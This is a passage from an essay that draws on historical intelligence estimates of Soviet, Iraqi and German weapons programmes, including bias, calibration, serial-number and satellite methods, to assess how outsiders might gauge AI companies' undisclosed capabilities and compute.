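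The analysts based the January 1950 limit on the American timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942, and would then progress as fast as the Americans had. The Americans took a little over 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test. The assumption about speed was very good, since the first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946 and the test followed 32 months later. With the right starting date, the same method would have given early August 1949.

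Steury considers the American experience a poor guide to the Soviet programme, because the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. Those advantages may have roughly offset their poor ore and war damage. The larger mistake was forecasting that the Soviets would take years longer than the Americans had.

The analysts were also misled about how the Soviets were making plutonium. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that the US had definite proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water, which some reactors need. It did not have even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite, which other reactors use instead. Reactors that used only heavy water could not yield enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson warned that a graphite reactor remained possible, and the Soviets did make the plutonium for their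 first bomb in one. American intelligence had noticed what looked like a finished plant for extracting plutonium, but Arneson suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract.

Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two in building their first atomic bomb, according to Burr (2009), a historian of nuclear weapons. Their best-known source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. As late as July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA's analysts still thought that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project. But espionage explains only part of the CIA's error. Without it, on Burr's figures, the first Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two or three years before the CIA's estimate of mid-1953.

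The US Air Force discovered the test by sampling the air. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive particles on its filters. The particles triggered the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. More planes then collected samples, and the US Navy analysed rainwater. Chemists could estimate the age of the particles because the products of a nuclear explosion decay at different rates. The amount of molybdenum-99 halves every 2.7 days and the amount of barium-140 every 12.8 days, so after ten days the ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards, and the experts concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded in Asia in the last days of August.

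The detection system had been running routinely only since that spring. In September 1947, Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered the Air Force to set it up, when analysts thought a Soviet nuclear test was years away. If he had waited until they expected a test soon, the planes would not have been flying when it happened.

On 9 September Hillenkoetter told Truman that the radioactivity might come from an atomic explosion in Asia, as Burr reports in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Eleven days later, analysts in Hillenkoetter's agency issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. They had so little contact with scientific intelligence that they did not know the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier.

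### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network that appeared to do civilian work on drugs and biotechnology. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and production sites worked under civilian cover, in addition to five military ones.

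Western agencies saw one dramatic sign of the programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. When reports reached the émigré press, American analysts re-examined satellite photographs and intercepted messages from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound and concluded that an accident there had released anthrax spores. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

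Some independent scientists found the Soviet account more convincing. According to the National Security Archive, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all were in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

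American agencies already understood a good deal about how the wider programme worked. In the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), several agencies described secret institutes that kept small stocks of new agents, and civilian factories that could start producing them in days to weeks. They did not believe that the Soviets had large quantities of the new agents, which seems to have been correct. In 2013 slides for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the historian Milton Leitenberg explains that the Soviets stockpiled only older types of agent and had the genetically modified ones ready by 1990.

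Intelligence agencies missed the scale and purpose of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, a British intelligence officer who worked on the subject recalls knowing "quite a lot of the bones" before 1989 but lacking detail about the weapons. Then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Davis's heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's revelations, because it meant that the programme was partly strategic, with weapons that could decide a whole war. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The factor of ten is best treated as approximate, since the size of an effort could mean staff, sites or output.

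The agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole, but they also overestimated parts of it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) listed fungal poisons among the weapons the agency believed the Soviets had developed. Leitenberg concludes that the Soviets never produced any.

Biopreparat's managers used several layers of cover. They told local people that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of it. They told staff with more access that the work was for defence. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that it was for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Others could probably guess, and Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have failed to understand its purpose.

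Pasechnik's account led to diplomatic protests in May 1990 and a visit by British and American experts in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned the sites and prepared explanations. In one building Davis found a steel chamber with a badly dented door, which he took as evidence of explosives tests. The hosts told him that workmen had dented it with a hammer while fitting it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and that autumn Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, left for the United States and gave a fuller account.

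Britain and the United States had tried to settle the matter privately, so the public learned much later than the governments did. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik in January 1993, more than three years after he defected, and noted that no British publication had done so before.

Insiders' accounts left some questions open. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. He also claimed that the Soviets had prepared SS-18 missiles to carry biological weapons, but FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas found the Soviets never completed or tested such a system. Even senior Biopreparat staff lacked access to the highest-level decisions, and the main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Historians still don't know whom the Soviets planned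 to attack.

### Iraq before 1991

In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the lighter kind that can fuel a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency kept visiting Tuwaitha about twice a year, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and did not enter the buildings where other work went on.

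Western agencies knew that Iraq was interested in a bomb and was buying centrifuge parts, but they generally thought it was still several years from building one. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American list of bombing targets contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later discovered more than 20, of which 16 were main facilities, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study of the campaign.

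The largest part of the programme used calutrons, machines that the United States had built during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A calutron fires electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms slightly more tightly, so they can be collected separately. The process is slow and expensive because the paths of the lighter and heavier atoms differ in radius by only about 0.6%. After the war, the United States switched to cheaper methods and published much of the calutron technology, and few analysts expected anyone to use it again.

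Calutrons were a sensible choice for Iraq because its engineers could build the large magnets and vacuum chambers without buying the specialised parts that foreign governments were watching for. Iraq also disguised the sites. David Kay, who led several of the inspections, later described how the Iraqis had left the calutron plant at Tarmiya without a security fence and brought in its electricity underground. Analysts who looked for fences and power lines therefore had little reason to suspect it.

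Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was exposed in stages. Foreign hostages held at Tuwaitha came home with traces of enriched uranium on their clothes. An Iraqi defector then described the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors found and photographed a convoy moving them, despite warning shots from Iraqi soldiers. In July Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium, and in September inspectors seized documents about the design of a bomb. Iraq did not disclose its 1990 plan to make one bomb quickly from research reactor fuel until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By then inspectors had worked in the country for four years, with far more access than any intelligence agency had.

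### What kept the three programmes hidden

| Obstacle | Soviet bomb | Biopreparat | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use work | Chemical plants in Germany | Drug and vaccine research | A declared nuclear research centre |
| Unexpected technical route | Graphite, when the evidence pointed to heavy water | Genetic engineering | Calutrons |
| Few people who knew | Closed sites run by the interior ministry | 30 of 4,200 staff at one institute | Secret work hidden from visiting inspectors |
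| Knowledge from others | Spies, and the official American history of the bomb | Published American designs for small bombs | Published American research on calutrons |

Dual-use work makes a weapons programme hard to detect because civilian sites use much of the same equipment, so seeing that equipment is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose 95% of weapons institutes have large fermentation tanks, but so do 80% of civilian ones. Seeing the tanks is then only 1.2 times more probable if the institute makes weapons. Five independent observations like this would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A chamber with marks from explosions is much better evidence, because few drug companies have one, but satellites can't photograph the inside of the chamber.

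A secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. If each person who knows the full truth has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of telling a foreign government, a group of 30 would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak over the 17 years from 1972 to 1989. A group of 4,200 would almost certainly have one. People with only partial knowledge can also expose a programme. The source at Bitterfeld could report the calcium shipments leaving his factory without knowing anything about the Soviet bomb.

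A country can enrich uranium by a method analysts don't expect, so finding no large centrifuge plant in Iraq was good evidence that Iraq had no such plant, but weak evidence that it wasn't enriching uranium. Knowledge from others shortens the schedule, because a country with results from the first country to build a weapon can skip the designs that failed. Analysts who use the first country's timetable should therefore subtract the time it spent on those designs, which is hard to do without knowing what spies have stolen.

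Better collection would not have entirely solved the problem, since the CIA had the calcium reports two years before the Soviet test. Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, later complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and blamed the reliance on geological reasoning.

### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

American forecasters underestimated the Soviet missile force after the feared missile gap turned out not to exist, and none of these obstacles explains why. By the mid-1960s satellites could photograph missile silos while the Soviets were still digging them, so the agencies counted existing launchers fairly accurately. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 1964 forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers for 1970, but the Soviets had well over 1,000 by then and were overtaking the American force of 1,054.

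A Soviet missile silo took roughly two years to build, so photographs showed what the force would look like about two years ahead. Longer forecasts depended on predicting what Soviet leaders would decide. In 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said publicly that Soviet leaders had concluded they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to catch up. He was assuming that they would accept permanent inferiority, which could not be checked against photographs.

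"Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy* by the University of Chicago strategist Albert Wohlstetter, compared 1960s forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with later counts. US defence secretaries had given these forecasts to Congress, each with a low and a high figure. In 51 comparisons, the low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint did so twice, and the high figure did so nine times. Wohlstetter was attacking the popular theory that the United States regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race.

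Critics, including the political scientist Michael Nacht in "The Delicate Balance of Error" (1975), objected to Wohlstetter's choice of evidence. The forecasts he studied began after the missile gap, so they left out the largest overestimates, which had helped to justify the American build-up. He also counted missiles and bombers but not missile defences. American officials had feared that the Soviets would build missile defences across the whole country, but the Soviets built them only around Moscow.

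The critics also questioned whether the published forecasts had driven American policy. McNamara's planners often prepared for a greater threat than they expected, so the United States could overreact even when its official forecast was too low. This is a good objection to Wohlstetter's conclusion about the arms race, but it doesn't affect his finding about the forecasts.

The 51 comparisons are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear, because the forecasts were not independent. Officials revised them each year for the same weapons, and one wrong belief about Soviet aims could have made dozens of them too low. If each midpoint were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at most two being too high would be less than one in a trillion for 51 independent forecasts, but the chance of all being too low would be 1 in 32 if there were only five independent judgments.

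## Which way do intelligence estimates usually err, and why?

Researchers who have tallied many intelligence estimates disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found mostly overestimates in American assessments of foreign nuclear programmes, while Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, found mostly underestimates. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because they counted different things.

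### Estimates of weapons programmes

Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) examines whether American agencies overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged the progress of 16 of the roughly 25 states that apparently tried to develop nuclear weapons. The agencies overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery. A later version of the study was published in 2014 as "Misestimation".

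Nine overestimates out of 16 programmes is weak evidence of a general tendency. If the agencies had misjudged all 16, with each error equally likely to go either way, they would have made nine or more overestimates 40% of the time. The evidence is stronger if they got some of the other seven right. With four correct judgments and three underestimates, for example, there would be only about a 7% chance of nine or more overestimates among the 12 errors.

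Later events can also change how a case should count. Montgomery doubted American warnings that North Korea was enriching uranium, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, a political science website, compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and from the 1960s underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. These results differ from Montgomery and Mount's partly because of what each study counts. Suppose an agency writes 20 estimates of one programme, 18 of them correct and two too high. A researcher who counts estimates would call the agency 90% accurate, while one who counts programmes might record a single overestimate.

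The accuracy of intelligence estimates also varies by period. Nicholas Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* covers 199 judgments from National Intelligence Estimates about whether countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The judgments were right 39% of the time in 1957 and 92% in 1960.

| Period | Judgments | Wrongly predicted that a country would seek the bomb | Wrongly predicted that it would not |
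|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1958 | 43 | 18 | 4 |
| 1960 to 1966 | 156 | 8 | 13 |

Anyone who studied only the 1950s would conclude that the agencies exaggerated, and anyone who studied only the 1960s would conclude the opposite.

The errors in estimates of Soviet weapons also changed direction. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compares about 300 American estimates of Soviet bombers and long-range missiles with figures compiled after the Cold War. Estimates of the existing ICBM force were too high under President Eisenhower, too low under Johnson and mostly too high again from Nixon onwards.

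Forecasts of when a new weapon would appear had no consistent direction either. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a defence of the agencies' record by a CIA official who helped write the estimates, gives these dates:

| Soviet development | Date of forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950 | 1952 | 1954 |
| Hydrogen bomb test | March 1953 | Possible by mid-1955 | August 1953 |
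| ICBM | October 1954 | About 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 |
| First satellite | December 1955 | Possible by 1958 | October 1957 |
| Missile defence | 1959 | 1963 to 1966 | 1968 |

Smith believed the estimates had given some advance notice of every important new Soviet weapon. The agencies were better at predicting what the Soviets would build than when they would have it.

### Forecasts of political events

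Analysts seldom attach numbers to their judgments, which makes them hard to score. In the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, however, analysts gave most forecasts a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 of these analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. For 94% of the forecasts, the analysts' probability was on the correct side of 50%. Someone who always predicted the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time.

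Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which penalises a forecaster for being confident and wrong. With f as the probability given to each of N events and o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

Brier score = sum of (f − o)² / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, which averaged about 8 percentage points. Events they called 75% likely were closer to 90% likely. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which suggests professional caution.

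About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score, but including them made the result only slightly worse. A follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found that the analysts were accurate but underconfident. It found no evidence that they did well mainly because the topics were easy.

A less flattering study, by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found them poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities didn't match how often the events happened. But readers had to infer many of those probabilities from the wording of reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on the study, points out that the inferred probabilities closely followed the readers' own opinions.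 The study may therefore have partly measured the readers' judgment rather than the analysts'.

The largest set of judgments points towards overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 answers from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were therefore especially prone to believing false statements.

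The surveyed officials gave quick answers, while the Canadian forecasts had gone through managers and often other experts. An outsider who estimates an AI company's lead alone in an afternoon is more like the surveyed officials, and so has good reason to use a wider range than feels natural.

Even the Canadian results may not apply to estimates of hidden technology. Analysts soon learn whether they were right about an election, but a government can hide a laboratory for long enough that they don't find out whether they were right about it. Mandel and Barnes also scored forecasts of whether events would happen, while the capability gap is a quantity. An outsider could correctly say every month that Anthropic has a better model than the public has and still be wrong about the size of its lead by a factor of five.

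### Why famous failures mislead

Bollfrass argues that famous intelligence failures are unrepresentative because legislators and journalists investigate mistakes but rarely routine successes. This selection can make the less common kind of error look more common. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 estimates, of which 50 are too low and five are too high. If two of the underestimates lead to public inquiries, and three of the overestimates do because they helped to start wars, the public hears about more overestimates than underestimates.

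Counting every judgment can produce a high accuracy rate simply because most of the judgments were easy. Smith guessed that the National Intelligence Estimates written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them easy. Even if 95% were correct, he wrote, the score would mean as little as a professional baseball team's record against amateurs. The same doubt applies to Bollfrass's figure of over 90% if many of the estimates were about countries that obviously had no weapons programme.

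### Recurring causes of error

Planning for the worst case reliably raises estimates, and looking down on a rival usually lowers them. Most other common causes of error can push estimates either way, which helps explain why the studies found no constant bias.

Mirror-imaging, the belief that others reason and choose as we do, led American analysts to assume that a Soviet bomber factory worked like an American one. It can also distort the questions analysts ask. An estimate from late 1961, reproduced by Garthoff, noted that Soviet officers were debating whether a nuclear war would last long enough to require mass armies, while American planners concentrated on choosing targets. Assumptions can matter more than evidence. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but were more accurate about Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

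An outsider who thinks like an ordinary software seller might assume that AI companies release their best model as soon as it works, and would have missed Anthropic's Model 2. Someone who would never release a dangerous model might assume that companies hold back everything impressive, so Fable 5 would have surprised them.

Analysts also make errors when they look down on a rival. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, links American predictions that put the first Soviet atomic bomb too late to a low opinion of Soviet industry, and many employees of American AI companies similarly underrated DeepSeek. Analysts can also forget that rivals react to each other. An essay published by the CIA acknowledges that American analysts rarely considered how far Soviet programmes were a response to American ones. An outsider who assumes that each AI company has a fixed release schedule will fail to predict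 releases made in response to a competitor.

Planning for the worst case is sensible for a government that would suffer more from underestimating an enemy than from overestimating one. It becomes an error when readers mistake the worst case for the most likely one, as they could easily do with the bomber forecasts. Cautious assumptions also compound. Suppose an analyst multiplies four equally uncertain, independent quantities, setting each at a level it has only a 20% chance of exceeding. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the true product has about a 5% chance of exceeding the estimate. An outsider who combines METR's highest estimate of Anthropic's pace with a four-month release delay gets a gap of 15 points, three times the gap from the central pace and a two-month delay.

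An agency's interests can affect its estimates even if nobody lies. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers, gave higher estimates of Soviet bomber numbers than other agencies did. *Misunderestimation* names policy as the main cause of mistaken nuclear estimates, ahead of culture and organisation. The Wilson Center describes policymakers who pressed for estimates of Soviet forces that suited their needs.

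Latham found that estimates of Soviet weapons erred more under more hawkish presidents, and attributes this to analysts' concern for their careers. Suppose a president is 80% sure that the Soviet force is large, and that good analysts always discover the truth while ordinary ones are right 70% of the time. The president then expects good analysts to report a large force 80% of the time and ordinary ones to do so 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If half of all analysts are good, the president should see a 56% chance that an analyst who reports a large force is good, but only a 34% chance for one who reports a small force. An ordinary analyst therefore has a reason to agree with the president, especially if the truth is unlikely to come out soon.

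Latham measured hawkishness from speeches the presidents gave before they could read secret reports, so the reports can't have caused the hawkishness. But only eight presidents held office in the years he studied, and one or two unusual presidencies could account for much of the pattern.

The same incentive applies to people who write about AI. Readers convinced that companies are hiding something extraordinary may think less of a researcher who reports a lead of three months. A safety organisation may get more attention by reporting a large gap, while a critic of AI hype may prefer to report a small one. Outsiders seldom learn the true size of the gap, so these preferences can skew estimates for a long time.

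People misread missing evidence in two opposite ways. Before 1991, analysts saw no sign of a large Iraqi enrichment programme and concluded that there was none. Team B, finding no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, suspected that the Soviets had hidden it. The right conclusion depends on how likely analysts would be to see evidence if the programme or system existed.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a model a year ahead of public models, and hears nothing for a month. If such a model had a 60% chance of leaking within a month, the silence lowers the probability to 15%. If the chance of a leak was only 10%, the probability falls to 28%. Silence can raise the probability only if a company with such a model is more likely to keep quiet than a company without one. That might be true of a company that usually publishes its results and suddenly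 stops, but not of one that has always said little.

Anchoring means starting from an earlier figure and adjusting it too little. The CIA kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb even after it raised its estimate of Soviet uranium. When the quantity being estimated keeps changing, anchoring can produce a permanent error. If the true capability gap grows by one point every quarter, and an outsider moves the old estimate only a third of the way towards the new evidence each time, the estimate will eventually stay two points too low, even if the evidence is perfect. Outsiders who estimate the size of each new training run by scaling up their estimate of the last one have a similar problem, because any error in the first estimate carries through to the rest.

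Analysts can overcorrect when they try not to repeat their last mistake. Mandel and Barnes describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish an agency for missing a threat, the agency then accepts more false alarms, and critics punish it for those. American agencies missed a threat in Iraq before 1991 and raised a false alarm about the country in 2002. Someone surprised by Claude Mythos Preview might now take every quiet month as a sign of a similar model. A reader who had believed the most dramatic reports about Q* might instead have dismissed the Axios report of November 2026, which Kaplan's charts partly supported.

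Intelligence agencies can reduce one kind of error without making more of the opposite kind. In Miller's data, false predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons fell from 42% of judgments in 1957 and 1958 to 5% in the 1960s, while the share of judgments that missed a real intention to get the bomb hardly changed, going from 9% to 8%. Satellites probably don't explain the improvement, because they were aimed mainly at other countries and couldn't photograph intentions.

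### How companies differ from weapons programmes

AI companies sell much of what they build, so outsiders can check their estimates far sooner than Cold War analysts could. Anyone who guessed in October 2026 how capable Anthropic's next public model would be could check that guess on 9 November. The best product on sale also sets a minimum for the company's internal capability, whereas analysts studying a secret weapons programme may have no such minimum. But outsiders get this feedback only on released models, so someone who learns to predict those accurately may still be badly wrong about models like Model 2.

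Companies also advertise their strength to customers and investors, while weapons programmes usually hide theirs. Public statements are therefore more likely to exaggerate a company's abilities than a typical weapons programme's, although Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have. Formal filings are more reliable than promotional posts because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its products, but companies can still leave out how far ahead their internal models are.

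Unlike Soviet bomb designers, AI company staff can leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them. This makes it hard for a company to keep a large lead over its rivals, so evidence about one company helps outsiders estimate the others' capabilities. That evidence is less useful for estimating the companies' lead over the public, because a secret such as DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws can spread among the companies without becoming public.

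Some of Bollfrass's findings about states probably apply to AI companies too. Estimates were more accurate where international inspectors had stronger powers, even if they checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Evaluators inside AI companies might have a similar effect. Estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that relied on imports, even though foreign purchases might seem easy to trace. Records of a company's chip purchases may likewise reveal less about its models than they seem to. Analysts also learned from the restrictions that governments refused to accept. A company's refusal to publish when it first used its models internally would be weaker evidence, because the company might only want to keep its plans from competitors.

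AI companies' capabilities are harder to estimate than Soviet missile forces were because they change faster. A Soviet missile silo took about two years to build, so a photograph stayed useful for a long time, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model began solving major problems within days of the start of its training. A company that has trained one good model can also immediately run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas the Soviets tested the SS-6 successfully but built only a few.

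## Which intelligence methods work on AI companies?

### Serial numbers

In early 1943, economists at the American embassy in London began to estimate German war production from the markings on captured equipment. German factories numbered tyres, tanks and gearboxes to trace faults and supply the right spare parts, and the economists used these numbers to work out how many had been made.

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and an enemy captures k of them at random. The highest captured number, m, is the minimum for N. Below it lie m − k numbers that nobody has seen, spread over k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1. The gap above m should be about as long, which gives

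N = m + m/k − 1

Futility Closet's *The German Tank Problem* (2016) uses the serial numbers 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89. The highest of the five is 89, so the estimate is 89 + 89/5 − 1, or about 106 tanks. The estimate is uncertain because the sample is small. If the factory had made 162 tanks, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five numbers were 89 or lower.

Shortly before D-Day, the Western Allies had only two Panther tanks to examine. The rubber tyres on their wheels carried the numbers of the moulds used to make them. Analysts had about 20 mould numbers from one tyre maker, the highest of which was 77, and estimated that it had 80 moulds, the same number the formula gives. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce, and from this they calculated that Germany had built 270 Panthers in February 1944. The true figure was 276.

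*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared the wartime estimates with the German armaments ministry's records. The table shows tanks produced per month.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

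The conventional estimates, which combined the views of American and British agencies, were between four and a half and eight times too high.

The method failed when the numbers did not cover what analysts wanted to count. Analysts estimated that Germany had built at least 670 V-2 rockets by mid-September 1944, but it had built 1,900. The Germans had fired many of the others in tests and numbered them in a separate series. Analysts also underestimated assault gun production in 1942 by 71%, because the people collecting markings preferred to look at tanks. By counting components, analysts estimated that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but it probably completed no more than 6,000 because it ran short of sheet metal.

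Outsiders could use serial numbers to estimate how many models an AI company has built only if the numbers ran in sequence from a known starting point and outsiders saw a fairly random sample of them. The numbers a company gives its training runs might qualify, but outsiders rarely see them. AI chips have serial numbers too, but the number of chips may be as poor a guide to the number of models as the number of components was to the number of flying bombs. Product names are worse because companies choose them for marketing and may skip numbers. For example, OpenAI went from o1 to o3 because a telecoms company already used the name O2.

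Labels such as "Model 1" and "Model 2" don't meet the method's assumptions. Anthropic assigned them to models it had decided to discuss in its August risk report, not to every model as it was trained. Readers also saw the whole list instead of a random sample. With m and k both equal to 2, the formula gives two models, which is the number Anthropic chose to label. Its other exploratory models may never get a label.

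Dates may be more useful. Allied analysts compared the assembly dates on captured German ammunition with the dates of its capture to find out how long it took to reach the front. Some AI models have similar dates in their names. The full name of Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's software ends in 20250514, and Anthropic released the model eight days later, on 22 May 2025. If the date refers to the final snapshot, the release delay was at least eight days. But companies can put any date in a name, so an analyst would first have to check these dates against known dates of internal use.

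### Satellite and thermal images

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, so they need chillers or cooling towers, which satellites can photograph. Analysts count this equipment to estimate how much power a site can use. Infrared images can also show that a building is giving off heat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using them to find hidden sites.

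Estimates of a data center's capacity based on its cooling equipment are useful but rough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis to estimate a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that a site's real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on fan speed.

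Images are especially useful for checking companies' announcements about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork visible from above was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

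*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how small a data centre must be for satellites to miss it. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis and that nobody had tried to hide those sites. They think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

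The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the odds that a much larger secret project would succeed. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to put their AI chips under joint supervision. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could hold back 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (80% interval). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group thinks inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group gave a secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. These are forecasters' untested judgments, and they assume that the American government acts competently.

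Satellite images also reveal more about how much computing power an AI company has than about how capable its models are. A company can train a secret model on chips that everyone knows it owns. Its largest sites use hundreds of megawatts and are far too big for satellites to miss, but from above, a building where chips are training a model looks much like one where they are answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but marks the site's user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

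If companies published how they divide their computing power, as Anthropic has proposed, outsiders could use images to check that the total was about right.

### Purchases, hiring and financial filings

Governments have long watched purchases for signs of secret weapons, with mixed results. Calcium from Bitterfeld was a real sign of the Soviet bomb, but Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. AI chip purchases are easier to interpret because the chips have fewer other uses and only a few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the data centres for only 15%. Sales records are therefore much more useful for identifying who owns chips than for locating them.

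Even totals can be very uncertain when buyers smuggle chips or rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's computing power, both equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. The people who made them were confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude. If ten times as much computing adds 10 points of ability, as in the earlier example, a tenfold error would exceed any capability gap a company has disclosed. American companies buy their chips more openly, so estimates for them should be better. Supplier records could also show orders for cooling and power equipment, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends monitoring to find undeclared sites.

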